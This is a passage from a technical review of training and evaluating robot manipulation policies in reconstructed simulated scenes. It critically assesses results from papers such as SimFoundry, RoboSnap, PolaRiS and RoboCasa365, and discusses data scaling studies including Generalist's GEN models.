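New backgrounds alone added almost nothing, so most of the benefit seems to come from new movements and object positions, with realistic surroundings adding some more. Each figure is based on 30 attempts, and the differences between neighbouring rows are too small to be confident about. Two other kinds of policy, Diffusion Policy and GR00T N1.6, also improved on both tasks with the 60% mixture, by 10 to 23 points.

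### The same task under changed conditions

A robot in a home has to work in evening light and after someone bumps its camera. Zhang and colleagues repeated all ten tasks with π0.5, changing one condition at a time.

| Change | Real data only | 60% real, 40% simulated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 41.7% |
| Extra objects on the table | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Room light off | 26.3% | 37.3% |
| Tablecloth added | 25.7% | 35.0% |
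| Object moved by 10 cm | 16.7% | 33.0% |
| Camera moved | 13.3% | 31.7% |
| Arm starts from a different position | 5.7% | 23.3% |

Changes in appearance did limited damage to either policy. Changes in geometry did much more damage to the policy trained only on real data. Moving the object by the width of a hand halved its success, and starting the arm in a different pose nearly eliminated it. The mixed policy kept more than half of its success in every condition. Thirty demonstrations from one camera position and one starting pose don't show a model how the picture should change when the camera moves, and a simulator can supply that variation with almost no extra effort.

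However, half of RoboSnap's simulated demonstrations contained these same six kinds of change, so the test measures how well the policy handles changes its developers anticipated. That is still useful, because people can list many of the changes a kitchen robot will meet. But it doesn't show how the policy would react to a change nobody thought to simulate.

RialTo also benefited from training that included variation expected in the real scene. Training with random clutter raised its success rate at putting a mug on a shelf from 30% to 70% when the real scene was cluttered, and from 60% to 100% when it was tidy. These gains are imprecise because each score comes from about ten attempts. Torne and colleagues suggest that practice with clutter helps a policy transfer to the real camera even when the real scene is tidy.

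### Objects the policy has not seen

Ranawaka and colleagues trained some policies on the reconstructed objects alone and others on those objects plus nine "object cousins", which are variants that SimFoundry generates. They tested the policies on real objects that appeared in neither training set. For the two-armed robot, they kept the total at 1,000 demonstrations, so any gain there came from variety rather than extra data.

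| Real objects absent from training | Twin only | Twin and nine cousins |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms, placing a pot on a stove | 14% | 64% |
| Two arms, stacking dishes | 21% | 42% |
| Two arms, throwing away trash | 2% | 8% |
| One arm, stacking dishes | 88% | 100% |
| One arm, throwing away trash | 0% | 8% |
| One arm, storing a marker | 4% | 4% |

The average gain is 16 percentage points, but half of the total gain comes from the pot, and the average without it is 9 points. The policy trained without cousins succeeded 91% of the time with the original pot that was reconstructed, so it had learned the task but failed when the pot changed. Training with cousins recovered much of that loss. On the marker and trash tasks, success with unfamiliar objects stayed at 8% or below.

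The single arm stacked unfamiliar dishes 88% of the time even without cousins. Its model had already learned from DROID's real recordings, which cover hundreds of scenes, so most of that ability probably did not come from the reconstructed scene. The two-armed policies were trained from scratch and depended much more on the cousins.

The team also tried one and three cousins. On unfamiliar pots, the success rate was 14% with no cousins, 38% with one, 16% with three and 64% with nine. There is no obvious reason why three cousins should be worse than one, so random variation is probably large, and any single score in the table could be off by a lot.

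Training with cousins also helped with the original objects. On the two-armed trash task, the policy trained only on the twin succeeded 97% of the time in simulation but never on the robot. With nine cousins, the success rate stayed at 97% in simulation and rose to 28% on the robot. The twin-only policy had presumably relied on some detail of the simulated bin or cup that was slightly wrong.

For variety, Zhao and colleagues gathered 2,000 photos of apples from the internet, turned them into simulated scenes with RoLA and generated more than 3,000 successful grasps. They used these to pretrain a network that predicts from a picture how to grasp the apple in it. They then fine-tuned the network on a few real demonstrations, and a motion planner moved the arm to the predicted grasp. The tests varied the apples, their positions and the camera viewpoint.

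| Real demonstrations | Without internet photos | With internet photos |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 20 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Only the last row has a sizeable difference. If the photos made no difference, a gap that large would still occur about once in 14 such experiments. Zhao and colleagues describe the experiment as a case study limited by their resources, and its result is mainly a reason to run a larger trial. They think the pretrained network can't feasibly be used on a real robot without any real demonstrations, because internet photos differ too much from what a robot's camera sees.

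### New layouts

SimFoundry's scene cousins rearrange the objects on the table. On rearranged scenes, a policy trained only on the original layout stored the marker 0% of the time, compared with 16% for a policy trained on other rearrangements. The rates were 28% and 64% for stacking dishes, and 0% and 36% for throwing away trash.

All of these scores come from simulation. The paper's abstract reports average real-world gains of 17, 21 and 40 percentage points from object, scene and task cousins. The appendix supports this only for object cousins, where the twelve real-robot comparisons show an average gain of about 15 points. The 21- and 40-point gains match the appendix's tables of simulated scores.

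Policies often succeeded less on the real robot than in simulation. With nine object cousins, the single-arm policy stored the marker in the reconstructed scene 60% of the time in simulation and 20% in reality. If the same ratio applied to new layouts, the 16% success rate in simulation would correspond to about 5% on the real robot.

The gap between 16% and 0% is also uncertain. All the single-arm scores are multiples of four, which fits the 25 runs per task that the team used elsewhere. With 25 runs each, chance would produce a gap of four successes to none about one time in nine. The results for the dishes and the trash are stronger, so the conclusion that varied layouts help in simulation looks sound. The team did not test whether they help as much on a real table.

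### New tasks

To test policies on new tasks, Ranawaka and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of π0.5 on the 13 tasks that SimFoundry had proposed for one cluttered table, using 100 simulated demonstrations of each. One version was the general model, and the other had already been trained on DROID's real recordings. They tested both on the 13 tasks and on seven others for which the policies had no demonstrations.

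| Policy | 13 trained tasks, real | 7 new tasks, real | 7 new tasks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID model, no SimFoundry data | 28% | 26% | 37% |
| DROID model, fine-tuned on SimFoundry data | 46% | 26% | 33% |
| General model, fine-tuned on SimFoundry data | 45% | 29% | 45% |

The paper highlights the 29% success rate on new tasks, three points above the DROID model's 26%. Even with 25 attempts at each of the seven tasks, the standard error of that difference would be about five points, so the true difference could easily be zero.

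More importantly, the two policies behind those figures started from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SimFoundry's data. A fairer test compares the DROID model before and after fine-tuning, and the model showed improvement only on the tasks it was trained on. Its success on those 13 tasks rose by 18 points. On new tasks, its real success stayed at 26% and its simulated success fell from 37% to 33%.

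On a more favourable reading of the 29%, simulated data may be a cheap way to adapt a general model to a particular arm and camera arrangement. The general model had not been fine-tuned on DROID, yet after 1,300 simulated demonstrations from one table it did about as well on new tasks as a model trained on a large collection of real recordings from that kind of robot. Confirming this would require the general model's score before fine-tuning. Either way, the ability to attempt an unfamiliar task would come mostly from the original model.

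The 40-point gain from task cousins reflects faster learning of a known task, not success at a new one, because the policy still had demonstrations of the target task. The team kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and replaced some of those for the target task with demonstrations of related tasks. With 13 related tasks in the mixture, simulated success rose from 20% to 60% at storing the marker and from 8% to 68% at throwing away trash. Practice at picking up a marker and putting it in a cup apparently helps with putting one in a drawer.

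### How much weight the trials can bear

If a policy's true success rate is p, the rate measured over n independent attempts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, that is about 16 percentage points for 10 attempts, 10 points for 25 and 3 points for 300. The largest differences between policies are much bigger than these errors. With ten attempts each, the 95% intervals for RialTo's drawer results run from about 55% to nearly 100% for the reconstructed drawer and from nearly 0% to 45% for the generic ones. Most of the smaller gains on individual tasks could disappear if the trials were repeated.

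To measure how well a policy generalises to new objects, a study needs many objects more than it needs many attempts with each, but most of these trials use few objects and many attempts. Twenty-five attempts with one unfamiliar pot give a fair estimate of the success rate for that pot but a poor one for pots in general, because the next pot may have handles the gripper cannot hold.

Ranawaka and colleagues describe 25 attempts per score for the two-armed robot, but 25 pass-or-fail attempts cannot produce scores such as 99% and 39%. The scores may include partial credit or combine several sets of attempts, so they are not strictly comparable with the single-arm results.

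Each team also chose its own tasks, usually ones its simulator could represent. Most involve solid objects and slow movements. Laundry is absent because the simulators leave out cloth. A system that does well on these tasks may do worse on ones chosen by the people who live in the house. Torne and colleagues also reported the best policy they obtained for each method, so all their scores are probably somewhat higher than a typical training run would give.

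The six papers report different robot experiments, so none replicates another's scores, but some conclusions recur. SimFoundry, led from NVIDIA, and RoboSnap, led from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, used different tasks and software, and both found that training on real and simulated data together works better than training on real data alone. RialTo and URDFormer both found that training in a targeted scene works better than training in a generic one, but Gupta was a senior author of both papers, so this agreement is less independent.

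The table gives one main comparison for each distance. The baselines differ from row to row, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable.

| Distance from training | Comparison | Result | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scene, objects moved | Imitation alone, then RialTo | 25% → 91% | Real robot |
| Same scene, changed conditions | Real data alone, then mixed with RoboSnap data (average of six changes) | 19% → 33% | Real robot |
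| New objects | SimFoundry without and with object cousins (average of six tests) | 22% → 38% | Real robots |
| New layouts | SimFoundry without and with scene cousins (average of three tasks) | 9% → 39% | Simulation only |
| New tasks | DROID model before and after SimFoundry training | 26% → 26% | Real robot |

There is strong evidence that training in reconstructed scenes prepares a robot to do a known task in a known place, and reasonable evidence that it makes the robot less sensitive to foreseeable changes there. The evidence for new objects is encouraging, but results depend heavily on the task. The one direct test on new tasks showed no gain on a real robot.

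These results favour specialised policies. A company could scan each customer's kitchen and train a policy for it, which would be valuable if the process were cheap and reliable. But every new kitchen and chore would need its own scan and training run, and training for one would help little with the next. Reconstructed scenes would speed up robotics more generally only if training across many of them produced policies that needed less training in each new place. None of these trials tested that on a real robot, since each policy was trained in only one or a few reconstructed scenes and their variations. Zhao and colleagues came closest, training a vision-language-action model on about 60,000 demonstrations generated from 2,000 photos of 12 environments. The model did well on most of its test tasks, but they scored it only in simulation and showed its real-world runs as examples.

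## Whether scores in simulation predict performance on real robots

A reconstructed scene can also be used to test policies trained elsewhere. Better testing could speed up robotics even if training in such scenes only ever produced specialised policies, because tests on real robots are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of human work, or 2.4 minutes per attempt. At that rate, it would take about 125 hours to tell a policy that succeeds 55% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time, since this requires roughly 1,500 attempts with each. Developers of language models, by contrast, can run each new version through standard benchmarks automatically.

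Much of the work of testing policies on real robots is resetting the scene. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that placed a T-shaped object by hand in 20 fixed starting positions and repeated this for every policy it compared. Simulated tests avoid this work, but they are useful only if policies that do well in the simulated scene also do well in the real one.

### How researchers measure agreement

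In a paired study, researchers run the same policies on a real robot and in a simulated copy of the scene, then compare the scores. They usually report two measures.

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If policy i has a real score Rᵢ and a simulated score Sᵢ, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages, then r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²). r is 1 if the pairs lie exactly on a rising line and around 0 if the scores are unrelated.

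Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, researchers find the other policies that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and take the largest difference between its real score and any of theirs. MMRV is the average of these differences over all the policies, so a perfect ranking gives 0.

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 60%, 50% and 20%, and simulated rates of 40%, 45% and 10%. The correlation is high, at r = 733/√(867 × 717) = 0.93, but the simulator ranks the best two policies in the wrong order. Their real success rates differ by 0.10, and the third policy is ranked correctly, so the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3 = 0.067. A developer who chose the policy with the highest simulated score would get a real success rate of 50% instead of 60%.

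Small samples also make it easy to get high correlations by chance. If the real and simulated scores of three policies were unrelated and normally distributed, r would still exceed 0.9 about one time in seven.

### Results from reconstructed scenes

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built specifically for testing. Gupta is again a co-author. A user films the empty scene and the robot separately, and software turns each video into a Gaussian splat. The software then attaches the robot's blobs to the parts of the arm so that they move with its joints. Generated objects complete the scene. Building it takes under 20 minutes of human effort and usually under an hour in total. Because the whole scene is three-dimensional, the simulator can also show the view from a camera on the robot's wrist, which many current policies need.

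The team tested a few related vision-language-action models, including π0 and π0.5, in six scenes at two universities. Each policy made 20 real attempts and 50 simulated ones per scene, with partial credit for completing some steps. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. By comparison, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, a popular hand-built simulation benchmark, although their real performance varied widely.

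PolaRiS scores also correlated at 0.98 with those from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people in different places reset scenes, run policies on real DROID robots and score the results. Jain and colleagues still don't consider PolaRiS a replacement for real tests, partly because RoboArena includes soft objects and complicated contacts that their simulator handles poorly.

Ranawaka and colleagues tested policies in SimFoundry's scenes on seven tasks, with 25 attempts per policy and credit only for completing the whole task. Five policies attempted the four easier tasks without task-specific training. Three policies, each fine-tuned on 50 real demonstrations per task, attempted the three harder ones. The correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.911, and the MMRV averaged 0.018. The policies came from different families, including a world-action model, so the result doesn't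 depend on one kind of policy. Each correlation for the harder tasks is weak evidence on its own because it rests on three points.

In RoboSnap, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.887 between simulated and real scores, with an MMRV of 0.0066, across ten tasks, using only π0.5 fine-tuned on real demonstrations. This suggests that the simulator can predict which tasks will be hard for a robot, which would help someone decide which tasks to assign to it. It doesn't show that the simulator can predict which of two policies will do better on the same task.

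Jangir and colleagues built RobotArena ∞ to cover many scenes rather than closely copy a few. It turns single frames from existing robot videos into about a hundred simulated environments, plus hundreds of variations. A vision-language model scores progress on each task, and people compare pairs of videos without knowing which policy produced which. From more than 8,500 comparisons, the team calculated a strength θ for each of six policies, defined so that policy i beats policy j with probability θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ). For example, a policy with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 75% of the time.

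All six policies did worse in environments unlike their training data and when the team changed colours, backgrounds or object positions, but their ranking stayed much the same. This stability shows that the benchmark is repeatable, though it is weaker evidence that the ranking matches results on real robots, because a flaw shared by all the environments could favour the same policy every time. Jain and colleagues point out that RobotArena ∞ can't test policies that use wrist cameras, because it pastes in a flat background.

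### The dispute over extra training

Unlike SimFoundry, PolaRiS briefly trains a policy on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data before testing it. The simulated data consists of about 350 demonstrations from 15 other scenes, which share no objects or tasks with the test scenes. This training takes less than 25 minutes and is meant to adapt the policy to simulated images. Without it, Jain and colleagues found that the correlation between simulated and real scores was too low to rank policies reliably. Training for too long also lowered the correlation.

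The team chose this remedy after testing images and motion separately. When a real robot followed the simulated arm's motion but the policy saw real images, success did not fall. When the policy saw simulated images and the robot moved normally, success fell by about 25%. This suggests appearance was the main problem, but the first test used real objects, so it could not reveal errors in simulated friction or contact.

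Ranawaka and colleagues rebuilt their own scenes with PolaRiS's tools and tested the same policies without the extra training. The correlation averaged about 0.31 across six tasks, at least 0.59 lower than SimFoundry's. They could not calculate it for the seventh task because every policy scored zero in PolaRiS. The averages below, calculated from the individual scores in their paper, show how often the policies failed.

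| Tasks | Real robot | SimFoundry | PolaRiS without extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four easier tasks, five policies | 49% | 47% | 18% |
| Three harder tasks, three fine-tuned policies | 50% | 14% | 1% |

These results don't contradict Jain and colleagues, who had already reported that PolaRiS needs the extra step. Ranawaka and colleagues tried a version of π0.5 with that step, and it scored higher in their PolaRiS scenes. They left it out of the comparison because they wanted to test policies exactly as they would run on a real robot.

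There are good reasons for that choice. Extra training changes the policy, so the simulator scores a slightly different one, and outsiders can't retrain a policy whose parameters a company keeps private. But a laboratory comparing its own policies can do the training in 25 minutes, and the same training works for new scenes. The comparison suggests that SimFoundry is better for testing unmodified policies. It doesn't show which system is better when each is used as its developers intended, and PolaRiS may also have done worse because a rival team built its scenes.

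### Video models as test sites

A video model can test a policy without anyone reconstructing the scene. Jain and colleagues tried this with Ctrl-World, an open video model, but the model often produced false images when the robot touched objects. It also ranked policies badly, with an MMRV of 0.22.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *RoboWorld*. They trained a video model on DROID recordings and gave it the opening images of RoboArena episodes. Eight policies made 4,186 simulated attempts of 30 seconds each, and GPT-4o scored the videos. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's real-robot leaderboard. The test took 100 hours on one high-end graphics card. The same attempts would take about 35 hours on a real robot, plus the time people need to reset the scenes.

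Part of the high correlation comes from the scoring. GPT-4o gives each attempt 0 to 5 points, and a policy can receive 3 or 4 points if it reaches the right object and the video model then fails. This avoids penalizing a policy when, for example, a mug vanishes from the video. But the score then partly measures whether the robot reached the right object, not whether it would have completed the task. Counting only full successes lowers the correlation to 0.901.

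The leaderboard also averages over many scenes and includes policies of very different ability, which makes ranking them easier than choosing between two similar versions of one policy. Jeon and colleagues then edited the opening images to show places like a spacecraft and a mine tunnel, and again found a high correlation, 0.970. However, they compared these scores with the same leaderboard, which came from ordinary scenes. The result shows that the ranking stays largely the same when the scenery changes in the video model, but not how well any policy would work in a real mine.

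Ma and colleagues studied what makes a video model a good evaluator. They collected 324,000 video segments generated by models entered in a public competition and joined them into complete attempts of 20 to 30 segments. People rated each attempt from 0 to 3, and an attempt could score 2 or more only if its outcome, success or failure, matched that of the real attempt. They then checked which automatic measures of video quality predicted these ratings.

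| Automatic measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
| Perspective and lighting look plausible | 0.86 |
| AI judge's rating of physical interaction | −0.11 |
| Surface textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| Background stays stable | −0.45 |

The last two are negative because a model can keep textures and backgrounds perfectly stable by generating a video in which nothing moves. Such a video doesn't respond to the policy's actions, so it is useless for testing. How the actions are fed into the model also matters. Supplying them as maps aligned with the image more than doubled the accuracy of the robot's path compared with no action input, while cross-attention, a common alternative, barely helped.

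Ma and colleagues also conclude that adding general video of physical events to robot data makes a better evaluator. With the added video, their average quality score rose from 0.565 to 0.614. But the gain came from texture stability, a measure they had already found misleading. The average of the other six measures fell from 0.619 to 0.612, so this experiment is poor evidence that general video helps.

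### Correcting simulated scores with real trials

A few real trials can correct for bias in a simulator's scores. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) combines many simulated attempts with a small number of matched pairs, each made up of a real and a simulated attempt that start from the same conditions. The basic estimate of real performance is the average simulated score plus the average of the real score minus the simulated score across the pairs.

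For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 30% of 1,000 simulated attempts. In 50 matched pairs of real and simulated attempts, it succeeds 30 times in reality and 16 times in simulation, a difference of 28 percentage points. Adding this difference to the 30% gives a corrected estimate of 58%. If the pairs are a random sample of the conditions being studied, this estimate is right on average, however biased the simulator is. A confidence interval must allow for chance in both the 1,000 simulated attempts and the 50 pairs.

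The reduction in real trials depends on how closely simulation and reality agree on individual attempts. Let ρ be the correlation between simulated and real outcomes across paired attempts. With unlimited simulated attempts and the best possible weighting of the two sources, the method reduces the number of real trials needed by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.5 therefore cuts the number by a quarter. Badithela and colleagues reported reductions of roughly 20–25%, which is useful but leaves most of the real trials still necessary.

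A high correlation between policies' average scores doesn't guarantee larger savings, because a simulator can correctly predict that a policy drops the mug half the time without predicting which attempts fail. Ranawaka and colleagues matched the range of starting positions in simulation and reality but not always the exact positions, so their correlation of 0.911 is little evidence that the two agree on individual attempts.

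### What a high correlation leaves open

Pearson correlation does not depend on the absolute level of the scores. If every simulated success rate were a quarter of the real one, the correlation would still be 1. On SimFoundry's three harder tasks, for example, the correlations were about 0.9 even though the policies averaged 50% in reality and 14% in simulation. Ranawaka and colleagues suggest that small reconstruction errors disrupt policies fine-tuned on real data, especially in long tasks. A developer could still use such scores to rank policies, but not to estimate how often a robot will succeed.

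The team raised the average correlation on these tasks from 0.90 to 0.95 by starting the simulated attempts partway through, for example with the drawer already open. This also brought the simulated success rates for storing a marker close to the real ones. But the real robot still had to open the drawer, so the simulated task was easier than the real one, and the closer match may be partly a coincidence.

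A correlation measured on one group of policies may not hold for another. The policies in SimFoundry's correlation study had not trained in its scenes. A separate table in the paper includes policies that had, and for these the simulator can get the ranking backwards:

| π0.5 storing a marker, by training data | SimFoundry | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated demonstrations only | 60% | 20% |
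| Real demonstrations only | 20% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 92% |

When the three equivalent versions of π0 are added, the correlation across all six policies is only 0.31, compared with 0.915 in the main study of this task. For throwing away trash, the correlation falls from 0.910 to 0.66. A policy trained in a simulator adapts to that simulator's images and physics, which gives it an advantage when it is tested in the same simulator. Developers who both train and test in reconstructed scenes therefore need real trials, or at least a different simulator, to judge whether their training worked.

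Rare failures are the hardest to check. A policy that breaks a glass once in a thousand attempts would probably break none in the 20 or 25 real attempts that these studies gave each policy. A simulator can run the many more trials needed to rule out such failures, but researchers would have few real breakages to compare with its predictions. Video models can also simulate dangerous situations safely, as Google's Gemini Robotics team has done with Veo, but their predictions are hard to verify for the same reason.

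## Scaling studies and robots in commercial use

Most policies in the robot trials learned from one or a few reconstructed scenes. Several robotics groups have now tested training on thousands of scenes or hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings.

### A power law for robot data

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how a model's error falls as its training data, size or computing power grows. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) gave an early example for robots, using only real demonstrations. The team recorded people using handheld grippers in 32 places, with a different object in each, and trained single-task policies on between 1 and 32 of these place-object pairs. Testers gave each policy a score of up to 1 in eight new places with new objects.

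The results roughly fit a power law, Y = βXᵅ, where X is the number of pairs, Y is the shortfall from a perfect score, and β and α are fitted constants. For one task, placing a computer mouse on its pad, the team predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. Policies trained on 32 pairs scored 0.933, so about 37 times as many pairs would cut the shortfall from 0.067 to 0.01. That implies α = ln(0.01/0.067) / ln(1,191/32), or about −0.53, so each doubling of the pairs would remove about 30% of the remaining shortfall. Cutting the shortfall tenfold would take about 80 times as many pairs, so a score of 0.999 would need around 95,000.

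That last number is unreliable because the fit uses only six points and the formula assumes that enough data can bring the shortfall arbitrarily close to zero. If a gripper sometimes slips for mechanical reasons, the curve will flatten. The results within the tested range are more useful. With 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations of each, policies for four tasks succeeded 85% to 92.5% of the time in unfamiliar places. For two of those tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, four people collected all the data in one afternoon.

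### More scenes or more demonstrations per scene

The same experiments separate the effect of variety from the effect of volume. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, performance stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair each time. Recording several objects in each place also made little difference once there were 16 places. Variety is harder to add than volume in the real world because someone has to travel to every new place, but generated scenes could make it easy.

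In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 tabletop scenes that software generated from written task descriptions instead of photos. They started with π0, a policy already trained on real demonstrations, and used reinforcement learning to make it better at picking up a named object and putting it on another. Every run used the same amount of computing, so a policy trained on 50 scenes got about a fiftieth as much practice in each scene as a policy trained on one.

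| Training scenes | Success in those scenes | Success in 50 unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% |

As the number of training scenes rose from 1 to 25, the failure rate in unfamiliar scenes fell by about 15% with each doubling, but beyond 25 it almost stopped falling. Choi and colleagues suspect that the policies had too little practice in each scene. They did not test this with more training, so adding scenes may instead have stopped helping.

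The unfamiliar scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, which made the test easier. On 25 scenes that the team assembled by hand with objects from a different generator, the success rate rose from 42.7% with one training scene to 63.3% with 50. Policies trained in three generated scenes scored 50.0% on that test, compared with 38.4% for a policy trained in three hand-designed scenes, so generated scenes don't appear to be worse for training than hand-designed ones.

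On a real arm, the policy trained in all 100 scenes succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the original π0 policy, in 120 attempts each. This is good evidence that the training as a whole carried over to the real robot. It doesn't show how much the variety of scenes helped, because the team never tested the one-scene policy on the robot. In simulation, reinforcement learning in a single scene raised success in unfamiliar scenes from 9.6% to 53.2%, a larger gain than the next 49 scenes added.

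In *RoboCasa365*, Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) trained policies in up to 2,500 simulated kitchens. They copied the floor plans of 50 American homes from property listings and combined each with 50 styles of appliances, fittings and surfaces. Policies trained in 5, 25 and 2,500 kitchens succeeded at short tasks in ten unfamiliar simulated kitchens 29.6%, 39.6% and 44.7% of the time, respectively. Going from 5 to 25 kitchens added new styles but no new floor plans, yet it improved success more than the hundredfold increase from 25 to 2,500. As in Choi and colleagues' experiment, the first few dozen scenes brought most of the benefit.

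More data can make a policy worse. Nasiriany and colleagues pretrained one model on 404 hours of human demonstrations, recorded in simulation, and another on the same recordings plus 1,615 hours that MimicGen had spliced together from them. They then fine-tuned both on 50 demonstrations of each target task. The model with the extra data averaged 35.9% success, compared with 40.0% for the one without. On multi-step tasks absent from pretraining, the gap was wider, with 22.7% for the model with the extra data and 32.3% for the other. They attribute the drop to the uneven quality of the generated recordings. The length of training was also fixed, so adding recordings of 60 short tasks left less time for training on human demonstrations of 300 varied ones. The project's first version, *RoboCasa* (2024), had reported a clear improvement from adding generated demonstrations, so the effect seems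 to depend on the rest of the training data.

Pretraining on 300 tasks instead of 50 raised the average from 34.7% to 40.0%, but it also used six times as many demonstrations, so the gain could have come from more varied tasks, more data, or both. Without fine-tuning, the best of four models completed only 4.4% of unfamiliar multi-step tasks after training on all 300 tasks.

The team also tested the data in one real kitchen. Adding simulated recordings to 140 real demonstrations raised average success on four tasks from 61.8% to 79.8%. The simulated recordings included versions of the same four tasks, so the result is stronger evidence for mixing simulated and real data than for robots learning new chores.

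### Pretraining on simulated robots alone

Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *InternData-A1*, tested whether simulated data could entirely replace real robot data in pretraining. They generated 7,433 hours of simulated demonstrations, covering 70 tasks in 227 rooms, and used them to train a model with π0's architecture. The only other pretraining data was the web data used to train the model's vision-language component. They compared this model with the official π0, which the company Physical Intelligence had trained on a private collection of real recordings. They fine-tuned both models the same way for each test.

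The simulation-trained model averaged 60.0% on 49 simulated tasks, compared with 55.0% for the official one. On five everyday tasks with real robots, it led by about 6 percentage points, which could be chance with 30 attempts per task. The two performed about equally on four harder ones, including folding garments and zipping a bag. The experiment shows that a developer without a large fleet of robots can reach a similar starting point. It can't show why the models performed so similarly, because nobody outside the company can inspect the private data.

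Simulated datasets are far from interchangeable, however. Tian and colleagues also pretrained the same architecture on three public datasets.

| Pretraining data | 49 simulated tasks, with clutter | Two real tasks, average |
|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment (real) | 11.0% | 38% |
| AgiBot World (real) | 12.0% | 55% |
| *RoboCasa* (simulated) | 11.0% | 18% |
| *InternData-A1* (simulated) | 26.5% | 75% |

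The 2024 RoboCasa data did about as well as the real datasets when tested in simulation, but much worse on real robots. Tian and colleagues attribute their own dataset's better results to its realistic images and larger size. Their dataset also includes the types of robot used in the real tests, which probably helped.

To estimate how many simulated demonstrations it takes to match real ones, the team fine-tuned their model for four tasks using either 200 real demonstrations or varying numbers of simulated ones. For sorting rubbish and wiping a stain, 200 simulated demonstrations worked about as well as 200 real ones. For flipping packages and picking objects by spoken-style instructions, it took around 1,600 simulated demonstrations to match 200 real ones. At the team's reported cost of under $0.003 each, generating 1,600 would cost less than five dollars, not counting the work of building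 the objects and writing the software.

These rooms came from an existing library, and the simulated backgrounds, lighting and table layouts only loosely resembled the test sites. Policies still transferred as long as the camera views and robot movements matched closely. Photo-based reconstruction may therefore matter less for broad pretraining than for tasks that depend on a particular layout, such as opening one drawer in a complicated cabinet.

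The successor model, described in *InternVLA-A1* (2026), still uses real robot data and human video alongside the simulated data from *InternData-A1*, which has a sampling weight of 0.64 in the training mixture. The group chose to combine sources even though it had already shown that simulation could work alone.

### Half a million hours without simulation

The largest robot datasets now come from people. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was adding over 10,000 hours each week. It fitted a power law, L(D) = (D꜀/D)ᵅ, where D is the number of recordings, L is the error in predicting the next action after fine-tuning, and D꜀ and α are constants for each set of tasks. Models with one billion parameters stopped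 improving early, while those with six billion or more kept improving with more data.

Prediction error is a weak substitute for measuring success, since the 2024 study found that it often failed to track how well a real robot performed. Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and more pretraining led to more completed tasks, but its formula doesn't predict success rates directly.

Generalist's next model, GEN-1, was trained on half a million hours of data collected with wearable devices and no robots. Generalist reports that after training on about an hour of robot data for each task, GEN-1 averaged a 99% success rate on servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a version without pretraining averaged 19%. The company had also changed its pretraining methods, added reinforcement learning and altered how the model runs, so the extra data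 explains only part of the improvement over GEN-0, and how much is unknown. Generalist acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported 59% average success on ten short tasks when the model was given a single demonstration as input, with no further training. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. The model's pretraining included no simulated data, but a real robot running the model could copy a demonstration recorded in a simulator. If this works reliably, developers could use simulation to show robots what to do and would need it much less for practice. Generalist gives no separate success rate for simulated demonstrations.

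Generalist's results seriously complicate the claim that cheap simulated scenes will speed up robotics. They support the expectation that robots improve with more data, but the data did not come from such scenes.

### The data gap and the missing sense of touch

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap", roughly the time a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. A person reading 240 words a minute without a break would read about 12.6 trillion words in that time. Goldberg proposed using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then collecting data while they work.

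By this measure, GEN-1's half a million hours amount to 57 years. At 10,000 hours a week, recording the rest would take nearly 1,700 years. The simulation software behind *InternData-A1* produces about 210 hours a day on eight graphics cards, so a thousand eight-card machines could generate 100,000 years of robot experience in about 11 years. But the scaling studies suggest that most of those hours would be wasted unless the scenes and tasks were varied. The comparison with text is also rough, because nobody knows how many hours of robot experience are equivalent to a trillion words. GEN-1 became reliable at a few jobs with a tiny fraction of Goldberg's total, so robots can evidently do narrow commercial work before the gap closes. The gap is still a good reason for caution about robots meant to do almost anything.

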